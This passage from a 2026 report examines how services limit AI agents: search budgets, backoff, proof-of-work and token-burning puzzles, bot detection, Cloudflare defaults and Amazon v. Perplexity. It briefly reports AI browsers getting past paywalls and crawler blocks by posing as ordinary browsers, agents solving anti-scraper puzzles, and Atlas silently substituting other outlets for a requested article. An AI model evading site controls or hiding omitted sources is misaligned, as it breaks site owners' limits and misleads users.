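Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still went over budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to its budget, followed by GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-IT often overspent even at prices above $50, where the budget covers fewer than 200 searches. Llama3.2-3B and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B changed how much they searched only slightly in response to the price. When the prompt left out the number of remaining searches and the models had to work it out, all of them went over budget. These are open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may do better. Still, an operator who writes a budget into the prompt should also have the harness count the calls.

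Enforcing the cap creates a new problem, because an agent that doesn't plan ahead uses up its allowance on whatever comes first. Wu and colleagues calculated the effect by keeping each model's earliest searches and discarding the rest. Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.68 on a scale of 0 to 1 without any searches and 0.82 when it was free to search, which it did for 95% of questions. With only enough searches kept to cover 40% of questions, it scored 0.74, losing more than half of the benefit of searching.

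Some of that loss is avoidable. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict, from the model's internal activations, whether it could answer a question without a tool. They gave the searches to the questions with the greatest predicted need, and Qwen3-30B-IT scored 0.78 with the same 40% allowance. The method doesn't always help. On a set of arithmetic problems where the tool was a calculator, it lowered Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.48 at a 20% allowance. It also needs access to the model's internals, which commercial APIs don't generally offer, and it ranks all the questions in advance. An agent tracking down a bug can't rank its future calls, because the result of each call determines the next.

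However, a cap doesn't always remove useful calls. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 on the same questions without searching and 0.86 when it had to search for every one. With GPT-OSS-120B, searching made the answer worse in 48 of the 150 cases where the model did well without it. In one of these, the model described the colour sky blue well from memory, but after searching it wrote about Coventry City football club instead. To estimate how much a limit harms a task, an operator has to look at which calls the limit removes and whether the task needed them.

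### Remedies and their limits

The usual remedy for a refused call is exponential backoff, in which the program waits longer after each failure. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for running agents on small models, retries a failed tool call after waiting one second, then two, then four, and reports an error to the agent only if the third retry fails. Those seven seconds would outlast either of the limits in Gupta's tests, but they would achieve little against GitHub, which asks clients to wait at least a minute when its reply gives no wait time.

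Backoff needs some randomness, called jitter, if many agents share a service. Suppose a service refuses a hundred agents at the same moment and tells each to return in 30 seconds. They all return together, a bucket of 20 tokens serves 20 of them, and the other 80 fail again. Adding a random amount to each wait spreads them out. *ClawEnvKit* does this for calls to the model. It waits a random two to four seconds, multiplied by the attempt number, and allows up to five retries. Five retries add 30 to 60 seconds of waiting, up to a fifth of the time allowed for the task. Jitter prevents wasted attempts but adds no capacity, so the last of *N* calls still can't run before (*N* − *b*)/*r*.

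It is usually better for the tool or harness to do this waiting than for the model to, because the retries then use no model calls and the agent can't give up early. In June 2026, *Add built-in safeguards against GitHub API rate limiting* (advancedresearcharray, 2026) proposed adding a layer to GitHub's MCP server that would slow rapid calls, track the remaining allowance GitHub reports with each reply, pause when little is left, and retry refused calls after the stated delay.

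Automatic retries are safest after a 429, because the service has normally rejected the call before doing anything. After a timeout, the call may have succeeded even though the reply was lost, so retrying without checking could create the same issue twice. Gupta's software kept a record of completed writes to prevent duplicates.

Long waits need different treatment. An agent that exhausts GitHub's hourly allowance early may have to wait almost an hour, and a tool that silently waits that long looks as if it has crashed. The task may also time out before the wait ends. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) allows each task a generous 3,000 seconds, still ten minutes less than the longest wait. The tool should instead return a clear message so that the agent can do other work or tell its user when to expect a result. A reviewer of danmoseley's proposal pointed out that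 "retry after 59 minutes" becomes wrong if the computer sleeps during the wait, and suggested including the clock time of the reset.

An agent can avoid the wait by making fewer calls. If the agent in the earlier example could fetch ten records with each request, its 200 calls would become 20. The bucket would serve them all immediately, and even four such agents would finish within a minute. This works only if the agent can determine in advance what it needs and the service accepts combined requests. The service may also count combined requests more heavily against the limit. GitHub's *Rate limits and query limits for the GraphQL API* describes an interface that assigns points to each query and limits each user to 5,000 points an hour, so combining queries there doesn't necessarily reduce usage in proportion.

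Caching avoids repeated calls by reusing an earlier answer. It would have suited Cursor's repeated requests for a tool list, which rarely changes during a session. It works much less well for an agent waiting for a test to finish, because the agent needs the test's current status. *ReliabilityBench* includes stale cached data among the faults it injects.

The remaining remedies change what the limit counts. Buildkite, a company that runs automated software builds, gives each user a separate allowance of 50 requests a minute for calls through its MCP server, according to its *Remote MCP server rate limits*. A busy agent therefore can't use up the allowance that the organisation's other programs depend on, as it can on GitHub. But several agents working for one user still share the 50 requests, so four tasks of 200 calls each would need sixteen minutes' allowance.

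Counting by task would be fairer to someone with several legitimate jobs. *EffGen* sets its caps by the type of task, from three tool calls for a short factual question to twenty for a set of harder, multi-step questions. The harness can apply such a cap because it can match each call to its task. An outside service can't do this unless the harness sends a task identifier, and a dishonest client could send a new identifier with every call. Counting by task also lets honest clients put more load on the service. If each of the four agents had its own bucket, each would finish in 180 seconds instead of up to 780, but the service would have to handle four calls a second instead of one. A service that can't handle that load still needs a limit on total calls.

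## Can a puzzle or a charge slow abusive agents and spare useful ones?

A scraper can escape a per-client limit by using many addresses or accounts, because the site can't tell that they belong together. The site can get around that problem by charging a little for each request, in computing time, a language model's tokens or money. A person who sends ten requests will hardly notice the charge, but someone scraping with ten million will, whatever addresses they use.

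### A price on every e-mail

The idea began with junk mail. *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1993; first presented in 1992) proposed that a sender's computer should have to compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function for each message. Lecture slides from *CS 686* (2017), a computing course at the University of San Francisco, list what such a function needs: computing it takes moderate effort, checking the answer is easy, and computing answers in bulk saves no work, so a thousand answers take about a thousand times as much work as one.

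Hashcash, the best-known version, uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of digits that nobody can predict without computing it. The sender takes a text containing the recipient's address and the time, and tries adding different numbers to it until the hash begins with enough zeros. In this method, called proof of work, finding a number that works can take a great many attempts, but the recipient can check it by computing one hash.

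Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost about a dollar a day to run, and the spammer would want another dollar in profit. At a tenth of a cent per message, the most that spammers used to charge, 2,000 messages a day would earn those two dollars. To keep the computer below 2,000, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds. But spammers would buy fast machines, and even the puzzles least sensitive to hardware ran four times faster on the best machines than on the worst. Puzzles hard enough to stop spammers would therefore limit an ordinary sender to only about eight times the average, which was about 60 legitimate messages a day per computer.

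Spammers can also hijack other people's computers instead of buying their own. If they controlled a million, holding spam to 1% of legitimate e-mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, which would require a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes to solve. That limit is about four times the average legitimate use.

Many honest senders send far more email than average. Laurie and Clayton checked one weekday's mail logs for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider and found that 0.62% sent more than eight times the average and 1.56% more than four times. Many people switch on a computer shortly before they send their mail, so they can't solve puzzles all night as a spammer's machine can. If the two thresholds had been divided into equal hourly limits, they would have caught 5% and 13% of legitimate senders.

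Laurie and Clayton concluded that requiring proof of work on every message wasn't viable, and that it could work only if honest and abusive use differed by many orders of magnitude. A writer at CircleID, an internet industry site, reports that Dwork later agreed hijacked machines had made the scheme unusable.

Others proposed requiring proof of work for only some mail. Adam Back, who invented hashcash, wanted to require it only for the first message between strangers. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring it only for mail that a filter classifies as spam. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, replied to Back that approaches like his might well change the calculation but would add many complications. Such approaches also lose much of the original appeal of proof of work, which was that the recipient wouldn't need to know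 who was honest.

### Anubis

Proof of work has come back as a defence against AI crawlers, which can burden small sites. The Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, publishes regional water data online. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) estimates that AI bots and crawlers made up 80–95% of the site's traffic over 20 days, enough to slow it for human visitors.

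Anubis is a free program that puts a hashcash-style puzzle in front of a website. The visitor's browser must find a number that produces a hash beginning, by default, with four hexadecimal zeros, which takes 65,536 attempts on average. The browser then receives a pass that lasts seven days. The case for Anubis, according to a 404 Media article excerpted in Slashdot's *The Open-Source Software Saving the Internet From AI Bot Scrapers*, is that the puzzle adds little work for one person but a prohibitive amount for a scraper that visits millions of sites.

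The security researcher Tavis Ormandy estimated in *Anubis* (2025) that a small cloud machine, of the kind Google offers free, would need about six minutes to earn a week's access to every site using Anubis. Such a machine computes about two million hashes a second, so it earns a pass to one site in about 0.03 seconds. Ormandy used the project's 11,508 GitHub stars as a stand-in for the number of sites.

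That assumes the scraper keeps its passes, and many may not bother. But even a scraper that solves a new puzzle for every page needs only about five minutes of computing for 10,000 pages and under nine hours for a million. The hashing can hardly be what stops anyone. A more likely obstacle is that simple scrapers don't run the code in a web page at all, so their owners have to rewrite them. Such an obstacle lasts only until they do. Codeberg, a code-hosting site, reported in August 2025 that many AI scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles, after Anubis had blocked most scraping for several months. (The report comes by way of Scrappey, a scraping vendor with an interest in the matter.)

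These checks delay most visitors very little. The browser puzzle in *NGCaptcha* (2025), an academic prototype, typically takes one to two seconds, and 404 Media describes the Anubis check as invisible. People with unusual or slow equipment have more trouble. Ormandy couldn't get into the Linux kernel's archives because he wasn't using a desktop browser, and he describes the Anubis forums as full of complaints from people with limited devices. Laurie and Clayton foresaw this problem. A puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast computer in 2004 could take an hour on a handheld one.

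Whether an agent gets past Anubis depends on its software, not its purpose. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) ran six web agents against test sites behind various defences, including Anubis, and some of the agents got past all of them. An agent that operates a real browser can leave the hashing to the browser and spend no tokens on it. An assistant that fetches pages with a simpler program can't run the puzzle, so any site that challenges it locks it out, even if it is fetching one page for one person.

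### Puzzles that use up tokens

Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, try to charge agents for something they can't hand to a browser. A throttling gate is a point where an agent must solve a puzzle before a service will answer it. Since every such agent contains a language model, they make the model do the work. They ask four things of a gate:

- Asymmetry: puzzles are cheap to make and check but expensive to solve.
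- Scalability: a service can produce billions of different ones without human help.
- Robustness: agents can't get round them with a web search, a solver program or cheap human labour, and checking the answers exposes the server to no new attacks.
- Compatibility: the service can adjust the difficulty, and agents that handle only text, or run on small models, can still take part.

The familiar puzzles fail by this standard. Graphics processors solve hash puzzles quickly, and many agents can't run the software these puzzles require. CAPTCHAs usually need images. Standard solver programs can solve logic puzzles, and checking a programming exercise means running a stranger's code. Hard science questions have to be written by experts.

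Kumar and colleagues settled on word puzzles. The generator picks a random word and writes a clue for every letter, each from some field of knowledge. The solver answers the clues and joins the first letters of the answers. In one easy example, the first clue describes the epic about the siege of Troy, and the answers (Iliad, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology) spell "isles". Harder puzzles have longer words and more obscure clues. A model that gets one clue wrong ends up with something that isn't a word and has to rethink its answers, which uses more tokens.

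The service prepares its puzzles in advance, first building a small set of examples graded by difficulty. One model, the generator, writes a puzzle, and several others of differing strength attempt it. If exactly the intended models solve it, the puzzle becomes an example of that difficulty. If too many solve it, the generator writes a harder one, and if too few do, an easier one. The generator then uses these examples, along with random words and subjects, to write puzzles in bulk. Another model checks that each puzzle has a solution before the service adds it to the bank with its answer.

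When an agent requests a page, the server sends it a fixed number of puzzles from the bank, one at a time, and checks each reply against the stored answer. It admits the agent if at least a set minimum are correct. This minimum matters more than the total, because an agent that needs three correct answers out of five and is confident of three can answer the other two at random. The gate can then enforce only three puzzles' worth of work.

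### What the tests found

On the hardest puzzles, DeepSeek R1 needed about 46,000 tokens to solve what o3-mini generated with about 4,900. The researchers put this ratio of solving tokens to generating tokens at 9.2, the largest they found. The ratio averaged 6.4 for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and 5.2 for other models.

They also put the gate on a website and on MCP servers, and recruited ten volunteers to attempt the puzzles without a language model.

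| Who tried | Passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, on the website | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
| o3, on the website | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| o3-mini, over MCP | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| o3, over MCP | 10 of 10 | 17 s |
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |

Kumar and colleagues take the human results as a sign that nobody could cheaply hire people to solve the puzzles. The same results also mean that the puzzles would block many ordinary readers, whom a CAPTCHA is supposed to let through.

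A cost ratio of six or nine also overstates the server's advantage, because it compares solving a puzzle with writing one, and serving a web page takes no tokens at all. If the server uses a fresh puzzle for each request, a client that sends 10,000 requests and never replies would use up puzzles that took 49 million tokens to write. Reusing puzzles saves tokens but lets attackers collect the answers. Kumar and colleagues concede that the gates cost more to run than they would like, and expect large firms, perhaps model providers, to offer them as a service. A model provider that did so would also earn money from customers who use its models to solve the puzzles.

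The models are from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have published a re-test of these puzzles on newer ones. A test of a different puzzle suggests how much models have improved. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) give the client a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and ask a question about facts scattered through it. Eight 2026 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored between 85% and 100%, using an average of 1,647 tokens and typically taking one to six seconds. Two simple scripts scored 21% and 4%. The server fills in a template and computes the answer without a model, in about a third of a millisecond. However, Xu and Li designed the puzzle to detect whether a language model is present, and it does little to slow one down.

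### Do the gates spare useful agents?

An operator using a weak model is quite likely to fail a puzzle. On puzzles of mixed difficulty, o3 solved 61%, o3-mini 57%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50% and GPT-4o 37%. Gemma 3 27B, which an operator can run without paying a provider, solved 28%, and a four-billion-parameter Gemma solved 4%. Requiring several correct answers widens the gap between strong and weak models. If each puzzle is an independent trial, o3 would solve at least three of five about 70% of the time, GPT-4o 27% and Gemma 3 27B 14%.

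An attacker can keep retrying with a weak model and still use fewer tokens than a stronger model would. GPT-4o used about 400 tokens per puzzle and o3 about 4,500, which works out to roughly 1,100 and 7,400 tokens per correct answer. Even under the three-in-five rule, with unlimited retries, GPT-4o gets through after about 7,500 tokens and o3 after 32,000. A gate that allows unlimited retries therefore delays the attacker a little, while an honest agent that tries once and gives up fails its task. To stop the retries, the site would have to recognise clients that have already failed, but it couldn't recognise clients even before it added the gate.

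Kumar and colleagues have two replies. One is that a service can lower the difficulty so that weaker agents get in. Their graded examples suggest that this would weaken deterrence less than one might fear. Going from easy to hard examples raised o3's token use by only 30%, from 4,430 to 5,760, while GPT-4o's success rate fell from 75% to zero. Some of that fall comes from how they selected the hard examples, which they chose partly because weaker models failed them. Difficulty seems to affect which agents get in much more than how many tokens they use. A site that wants to increase agents' token use would do better to increase the number of easy puzzles.

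Their other reply is that people and known agents can sign in and skip the puzzles. This works for those who have an account or a device that can verify them, but it helps less with public pages that anyone should be able to read without an account. Once a site can identify its regular users, it can also give each of them an ordinary rate limit and use the puzzle only for strangers, much as Back proposed for e-mail.

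### One page or ten thousand

Whether the burden of a puzzle or charge falls on the right people depends largely on how much access an agent gets each time it passes. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an agent using MCP could receive a token that admits it for the rest of the session. Dwork and Naor's scheme depended on heavy users having to do proportionally more work, and a session token largely removes that requirement because an agent that passes once can then make many requests.

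If a pass costs *K* and covers *m* pages, a client that reads *n* pages pays

$$\frac{K\,\lceil n/m \rceil}{n}$$

per page, where the brackets mean rounding up. Take *K* as 46,000 tokens, the highest figure in the tests, and suppose a million tokens cost $10. A pass then costs 46 cents.

| One pass covers | Reader, 1 page | Research agent, 40 pages | Scraper, 10,000 pages | Scraper's cost per page |
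|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 page | $0.46 | $18.40 | $4,600 | $0.46 |
| 100 pages | $0.46 | $0.46 | $46 | $0.0046 |
| A whole session | $0.46 | $0.46 | $0.46 | $0.000046 |

With a session pass, the person who wanted one page pays 10,000 times as much per page as the scraper. Charging for every page makes their cost per page equal, but the research agent's job then costs more than most people would pay for it. A puzzle that costs less to solve would shrink every figure in the table without changing the ratios. Xu and Li acknowledge the same problem, that a client can use a model to pass one check and then a script to do the rest.

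A pass that covers a hundred pages looks like the best compromise, but it works only if the site counts pages and cuts the client off at a hundred. The puzzle then becomes a way to renew a call budget. That is a reasonable use for it, since the scraper must solve a hundred puzzles and the research agent only one.

Passes can also expire after a set time. The design in *Sustained Participation as a Security Resource* (2026) requires every identity to keep answering challenges in each time window, so the work grows in proportion to the number of identities and windows. It doesn't try to distinguish people from AI systems, and both must do the same work. This design suits a site where the main concern is large numbers of fake accounts. It would do little to stop a scraper that takes everything within one window, and it would repeatedly challenge an agent that watches a single page all day.

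### Who ends up paying

A uniform price stops requests that are worth less than that price to their senders, and these aren't necessarily the harmful ones. Laurie and Clayton noticed this with spam, which would still have made money at 2,000 messages a day if it advertised highly profitable goods. An attacker will pay 46 cents to get a confidential file, but someone whose agent is checking a shop's opening hours won't. Years later, in a mailing-list thread called *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton wrote that anyone who thinks proof of work can sort good senders from bad has misunderstood it.

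Someone other than the abuser may pay. Spammers got around the cost by using hijacked computers, and an agent hijacked by a malicious web page would solve the puzzles with its owner's tokens. Gates also make it normal for agents to do work on a site's demand. An agent that will spend 46,000 tokens whenever a site requires it is an easy target for attacks that run up a bill with pointless work.

Charging still suits scraping better than it suited e-mail. In Laurie and Clayton's analysis, the volume of e-mail that had to be stopped was four or eight times what the average sender sent, whereas a scraper may take 10,000 pages for every one that a reader wants. A per-page charge too small for the reader to notice can therefore still add up for the scraper.

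The simplest way to charge per page is with money. The price is the same for owners of weak and strong models, no computing is wasted, and the site keeps the proceeds. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare figures from mid-2025 that show why publishers might want such a fee. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, OpenAI's crawler about 1,700 and Anthropic's about 73,000. At a tenth of a cent per page, the companies would pay about 1.4 cents, $1.70 and $73 per visitor, respectively. The research agent's owner would pay four cents for 40 pages, and the scraper's owner would pay $10 for 10,000.

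A ten-dollar charge may not deter the scraper, but if it covers the cost of serving the pages, the site is no worse off when the scraper comes back. A puzzle protects the site only if it drives the scraper away, because the site gets nothing from the scraper's work in solving it.

Small charges add up when everyone has to pay them. At one cent per e-mail, 25 billion legitimate messages a day would cost $91 billion a year, according to Laurie and Clayton's conference slides. Payment also brings back the problem of identity, since a site needs an account or wallet to charge, and thieves can use stolen ones. A site that requires payment also shuts out any agent whose user hasn't given it money to spend, or whose money the site has no way to collect.

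## What do websites' blocks cost people who use agents?

Many websites block agents outright instead of giving them puzzles or charging them. Ordinary users began to notice in autumn 2026, after Meta launched Muse in early September and OpenAI launched Dots at the end of the month. Both are personal agents that can shop and book on the web. By mid-October, users of both were complaining that major sites had blocked their agents, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026). Some of these sites blocked the agents deliberately, and others did so by accident. In either case, the user has to do the task by hand or go without.

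### Sites that refuse agents on purpose

Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that users saw a popup accusing an "unauthorized AI agent" of violating Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon objects, among other things, that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Both companies could be right, since Meta could store a password on its own systems while hiding it from the model. Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

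On JPMorgan Chase's October earnings call, chief financial officer Jeremy Barnum said that some agents transfer money using customers' login details and screen scraping, which means reading the account pages as a person would see them. He called these methods "not secure", according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*. The bank blocks them where it can, and Barnum warned that customers who share their credentials could be responsible for what an agent does.

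Banks have a strong case for blocking agents that log in with a customer's password. An agent given the password to fetch last month's statement can also send money, and one wrong transfer may do serious damage. A bank could spare customers most of the trouble that blocking causes by issuing agents a separate credential that can read statements but not move money.

Some refusals are more plainly commercial. Yelp admits only agents whose makers pay for its data licensing programme, and eBay's user agreement prohibits agents from buying without eBay's permission. VirasoroVirtual lists Delta Air Lines among the companies that stop agents from booking, but Delta told TechCrunch only that it has no integration for them. Engadget notes that the airline didn't confirm whether it deliberately blocks any particular agent.

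### Sites that block agents by accident

Walmart is one of Meta's retail partners, and Muse is supposed to be able to shop there, but Walmart's human-verification checks have interrupted it. Walmart says it didn't intend this. Zillow, a property site, acknowledges that its defences against scraping sometimes catch agents it permits.

A false alarm can also affect more than the task itself. Some people on Reddit reported that Google had blocked accounts that use Muse for "suspicious activity". Losing access to an e-mail account, even briefly, is much worse than having to buy one's own groceries. Chris Canal, who runs the AI safety evaluator EquiStamp, told reporters that sites set up these defences against bots that try to defraud or hack them, and that personal agents trigger them too.

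Often users can't tell which kind of block they've hit. Users said their agents had worked on Cars.com and Amtrak and then stopped working there, and they didn't know why. A user who doesn't know that a site has banned agents may tell the agent to try again instead of doing the job by hand, and repeated attempts make the agent look even more like a bot.

### How a site decides that a visitor is a bot

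The simplest way for a site to block agents is to publish a file called robots.txt that lists the programs it wants to keep out. Compliance with the file is voluntary. In November 2025, Amazon's file banned ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a live page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks more of OpenAI's ChatGPT web crawlers* (2025). Liu (2025) contrasts robots.txt with reverse proxies, services such as Cloudflare that sit between a site and its visitors and can enforce a block.

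To catch programs that don't give their names, a detector has to rely on indirect signs.

| Signal | What looks suspicious | Agents likely to trigger it | People who may trigger it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | A data centre, or one address with a great deal of traffic | Agents that run in the cloud | People on VPNs or large office networks |
| Browser traits | Missing features, or settings typical of automation software | Agents with a stripped-down browser | People with old devices or strict privacy settings |
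| Pace and movement | Pages opened too fast to read, clicks with no mouse movement | Most agents | People who navigate by keyboard or use assistive software |
| Declared identity | A name on the site's blocklist | Agents that identify themselves | Hardly anyone |

A detector typically combines such signals into a score and challenges or blocks visitors who score too high. The first three signals don't show whether a visitor is doing anything wrong, and the fourth catches only agents that identify themselves as agents.

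Where an agent runs affects how easily a site can detect it. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, and each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, according to *Les sites web tel qu'Amazon, Delta et JPMorgan Chase ferment leurs portes*. Their requests probably come from data-centre addresses, which few human shoppers use. Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the AI company Perplexity, runs on the user's own computer, so a shop sees the customer's usual network address and a normal browser.

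For CJR's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), journalists asked Comet and Atlas, a similar browser from OpenAI, for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review. Both produced it, while the ordinary ChatGPT and Perplexity interfaces replied that they couldn't because the magazine had blocked their crawlers. The site couldn't distinguish Atlas's agent from a person using Chrome, and its paywall only covered text that the page had already loaded. CJR also warned that blocking sessions like Atlas's might shut out human readers.

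Suppose a shop gets 10,000 visits a day, 200 of them by agents. If the agents' visits look exactly like people's, a rule that blocks half of the agents also blocks half of the people, or 100 agents and 4,900 people. A detector with better signals might block 80% of the agents and only 2% of the people, but that is still more people (196) than agents (160). Many of those agents would have been shopping for a customer.

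A CAPTCHA does less harm to people than an outright block, because most can solve it and continue. If an agent hands the test to a user who isn't watching, a job that was meant to run overnight may wait until morning. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues found that some agents got through by themselves on their test sites. Canal expects more sites, even grocery shops, to make visitors prove that they are human, which would also inconvenience people who never use an agent.

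### What Cloudflare blocks by default

Cloudflare's settings matter a good deal because the company protects over a fifth of the world's websites, by an estimate in Cybernews' *AI blockade*. Its customers can now set separate rules for three kinds of automated visitor:

- search crawlers, which index pages so that people can find them
- training bots, which collect text for building AI models
- agents, which visit a page on behalf of a user

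Engadget reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for new domains have allowed search crawlers but blocked training bots and agents on pages that show ads. Site owners can change these settings.

The default makes sense for a publisher that depends on advertising. Search engines send it readers who see the ads, but people whose agents read the page for them never do. For the user, though, the agent is replacing a visit they would have made themselves. Under this default, an agent comparing advice from ten ad-funded hobby sites could be blocked from all of them, but it would still have access to a shop that shows no ads. The default therefore probably hinders research more than shopping.

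Separate categories still help users, because a site can now block training bots without blocking its customers' agents. But the sorting works only if Cloudflare can tell each visitor's purpose. One crawler may gather pages for both search and training, and Cloudflare has begun to block crawlers that do both, according to VirasoroVirtual. An agent in an ordinary browser on its user's own computer doesn't state its purpose, so the rule for agents probably catches mainly those that identify themselves.

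### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity hasn't yet settled whether a shop can keep out an agent that a customer has let into their account.

Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products had no permission to use the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text naming the software, which would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

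Amazon argues that Comet endangers customers' data and that Perplexity ignored repeated requests to stop. It also argues that companies buying on a customer's behalf should identify themselves and accept a shop's decision to refuse them, just as food delivery apps should with restaurants.

Perplexity answers that users have authorised the agent and are as entitled to use it as they are to use a human assistant. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*, it also accuses Amazon of protecting its advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" for the ads.

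Both analogies are imperfect. Unlike a delivery app, which runs its own marketplace, Comet uses one customer's account much as that customer would. But a customer who hires an assistant can't require every shop to serve the assistant. Amazon brings in about $56 billion a year from advertising, according to Modern Retail, and has its own agent, Buy for Me, that shops on other brands' sites. The security risks are real, but these business interests suggest that Amazon might keep outside agents away even if they were perfectly secure.

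In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found that Amazon would probably win because it had refused permission, and its customers' consent didn't override that refusal (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order on 4 August. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity itself had accessed its computers, but the court found that the users had accessed them. The agent takes screenshots in the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the store, according to the opinion, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The court added that the ban "would impair consumer choice".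 On 10 September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The decision depended on who accessed the store, so it doesn't establish that a customer's permission overrides the shop's refusal. It also doesn't seem to stop a shop from blocking agents by technical means, as Amazon did to Muse less than seven weeks later. The court's reasoning may help cloud agents less, because they connect to the shop from a computer run by the agent's maker.

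Amazon has since filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law, according to Constantin. In December, a judge dismissed part of it but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

According to the digital rights group EFF, the appeals court warned that Amazon's reading of the hacking law could expose users themselves to criminal liability. A contract argument carries a milder risk for users, who might lose their accounts because they are the ones who accepted Amazon's conditions of use.

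### What a signed identity proves

A user-agent string is a poor form of identification, because any scraper can claim to be Muse. It also gives an honest agent little reason to use its real name, as Perplexity's refusal suggests. Web Bot Auth, a scheme for signing automated web requests, deals with the forgery. It works in four steps:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own domain.
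2. Before each request, the agent's software uses the private key to sign a few details, such as the name of the site it is contacting and the times at which the signature begins and expires.
3. The software sends the signature with the request and indicates where to find the public key.
4. The site checks the signature against the public key and then applies whatever rule it has for that provider.

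A valid signature shows that someone holding the provider's private key recently signed a request for this site. A scraper without the key can't produce one. A dishonest site that receives a signature can't use it to impersonate the agent at another site, because the signature covers the first site's name.

Signing requests would prevent much of the accidental blocking. Walmart could exempt signed requests from Muse from its human checks, and Zillow could do the same for the agents it permits, even if the requests came from a data centre. A site could also refuse a signed agent without turning away people whose requests look similar. But an agent that expects to be refused has no reason to sign, so sites would need to offer something in return, such as access or a higher rate limit.

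The signature doesn't show what the user asked for or prove that the account's owner agreed to let the agent in, and an agent under an attacker's control still signs its requests validly. Small providers also have trouble being recognized, because a shop has no particular reason to trust a key published by someone who runs a homemade agent.

If every Muse user's requests carry the same key and a site sets its rate limit by key, millions of people share one allowance. Giving each user a separate key would fix that but would also make it easier for sites to track each person.

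Signing works best where a site already allows agents. Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, offers checkout tools that let compatible agents fill in an order and submit it once the buyer confirms. If the checkout requires the buyer to log in or verify a payment, the agent hands control back, which takes the user a little time but doesn't end the task. Meta has made agreements with Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and Walmart. Such deals help customers of large agent makers at large shops but leave out people whose agent comes from a company too small to negotiate.

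### How many tasks fail?

Surveys of blocking mostly measure sites' policies, which makes it hard to work out how many tasks fail. The security company ImmuniWeb examined 1,807 major websites in 2025. According to Cybernews, it found that 81 of 98 newspapers and magazines blocked AI bots, as did 43% of leading banks and 36% of universities, though these figures mainly concern crawlers.

D3 Research looked more directly at agents in August 2026. It rated the 10,000 highest-ranked domains and could read policy files for 5,577 of them, according to *AI agents expose revenue gaps across major websites* (Tarre, 2026). Of those 5,577, 84% got a D or an F for how they manage agents, but a site with a low grade doesn't necessarily block them. Most sites let agents in without having deliberately decided to. Others had broad rules that shut out customers' agents along with training crawlers.

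The real failure rate could be higher or lower than these figures. A bank that bans a crawler by name may not notice an agent in a customer's browser. A shop with no rule against agents may still stop them with a CAPTCHA, as Walmart did. Complaints on Reddit are evidence that blocks happen, but people whose agents worked have little reason to post. A better estimate would come from giving people and agents the same tasks on the same live sites, from both home and data-centre connections, and recording where each attempt stopped.

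Even that would miss tasks that the agent finishes with a worse result. If someone asks an agent for the cheapest kettle and Amazon blocks it, the agent may compare the remaining shops and recommend the cheapest one it finds there. Amazon may well have had the best price, since it handles nearly 40% of US online retail spending, according to Modern Retail. The user won't know that Amazon was left out unless the agent mentions it.

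CJR saw a similar substitution when it asked Atlas to summarise a New York Times article. Atlas avoided the newspaper, which is suing OpenAI, and summarised reporting from four other outlets. Atlas did this on its own, but a website's block could easily lead to the same kind of answer.

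## How can a control infer what an agent intends?

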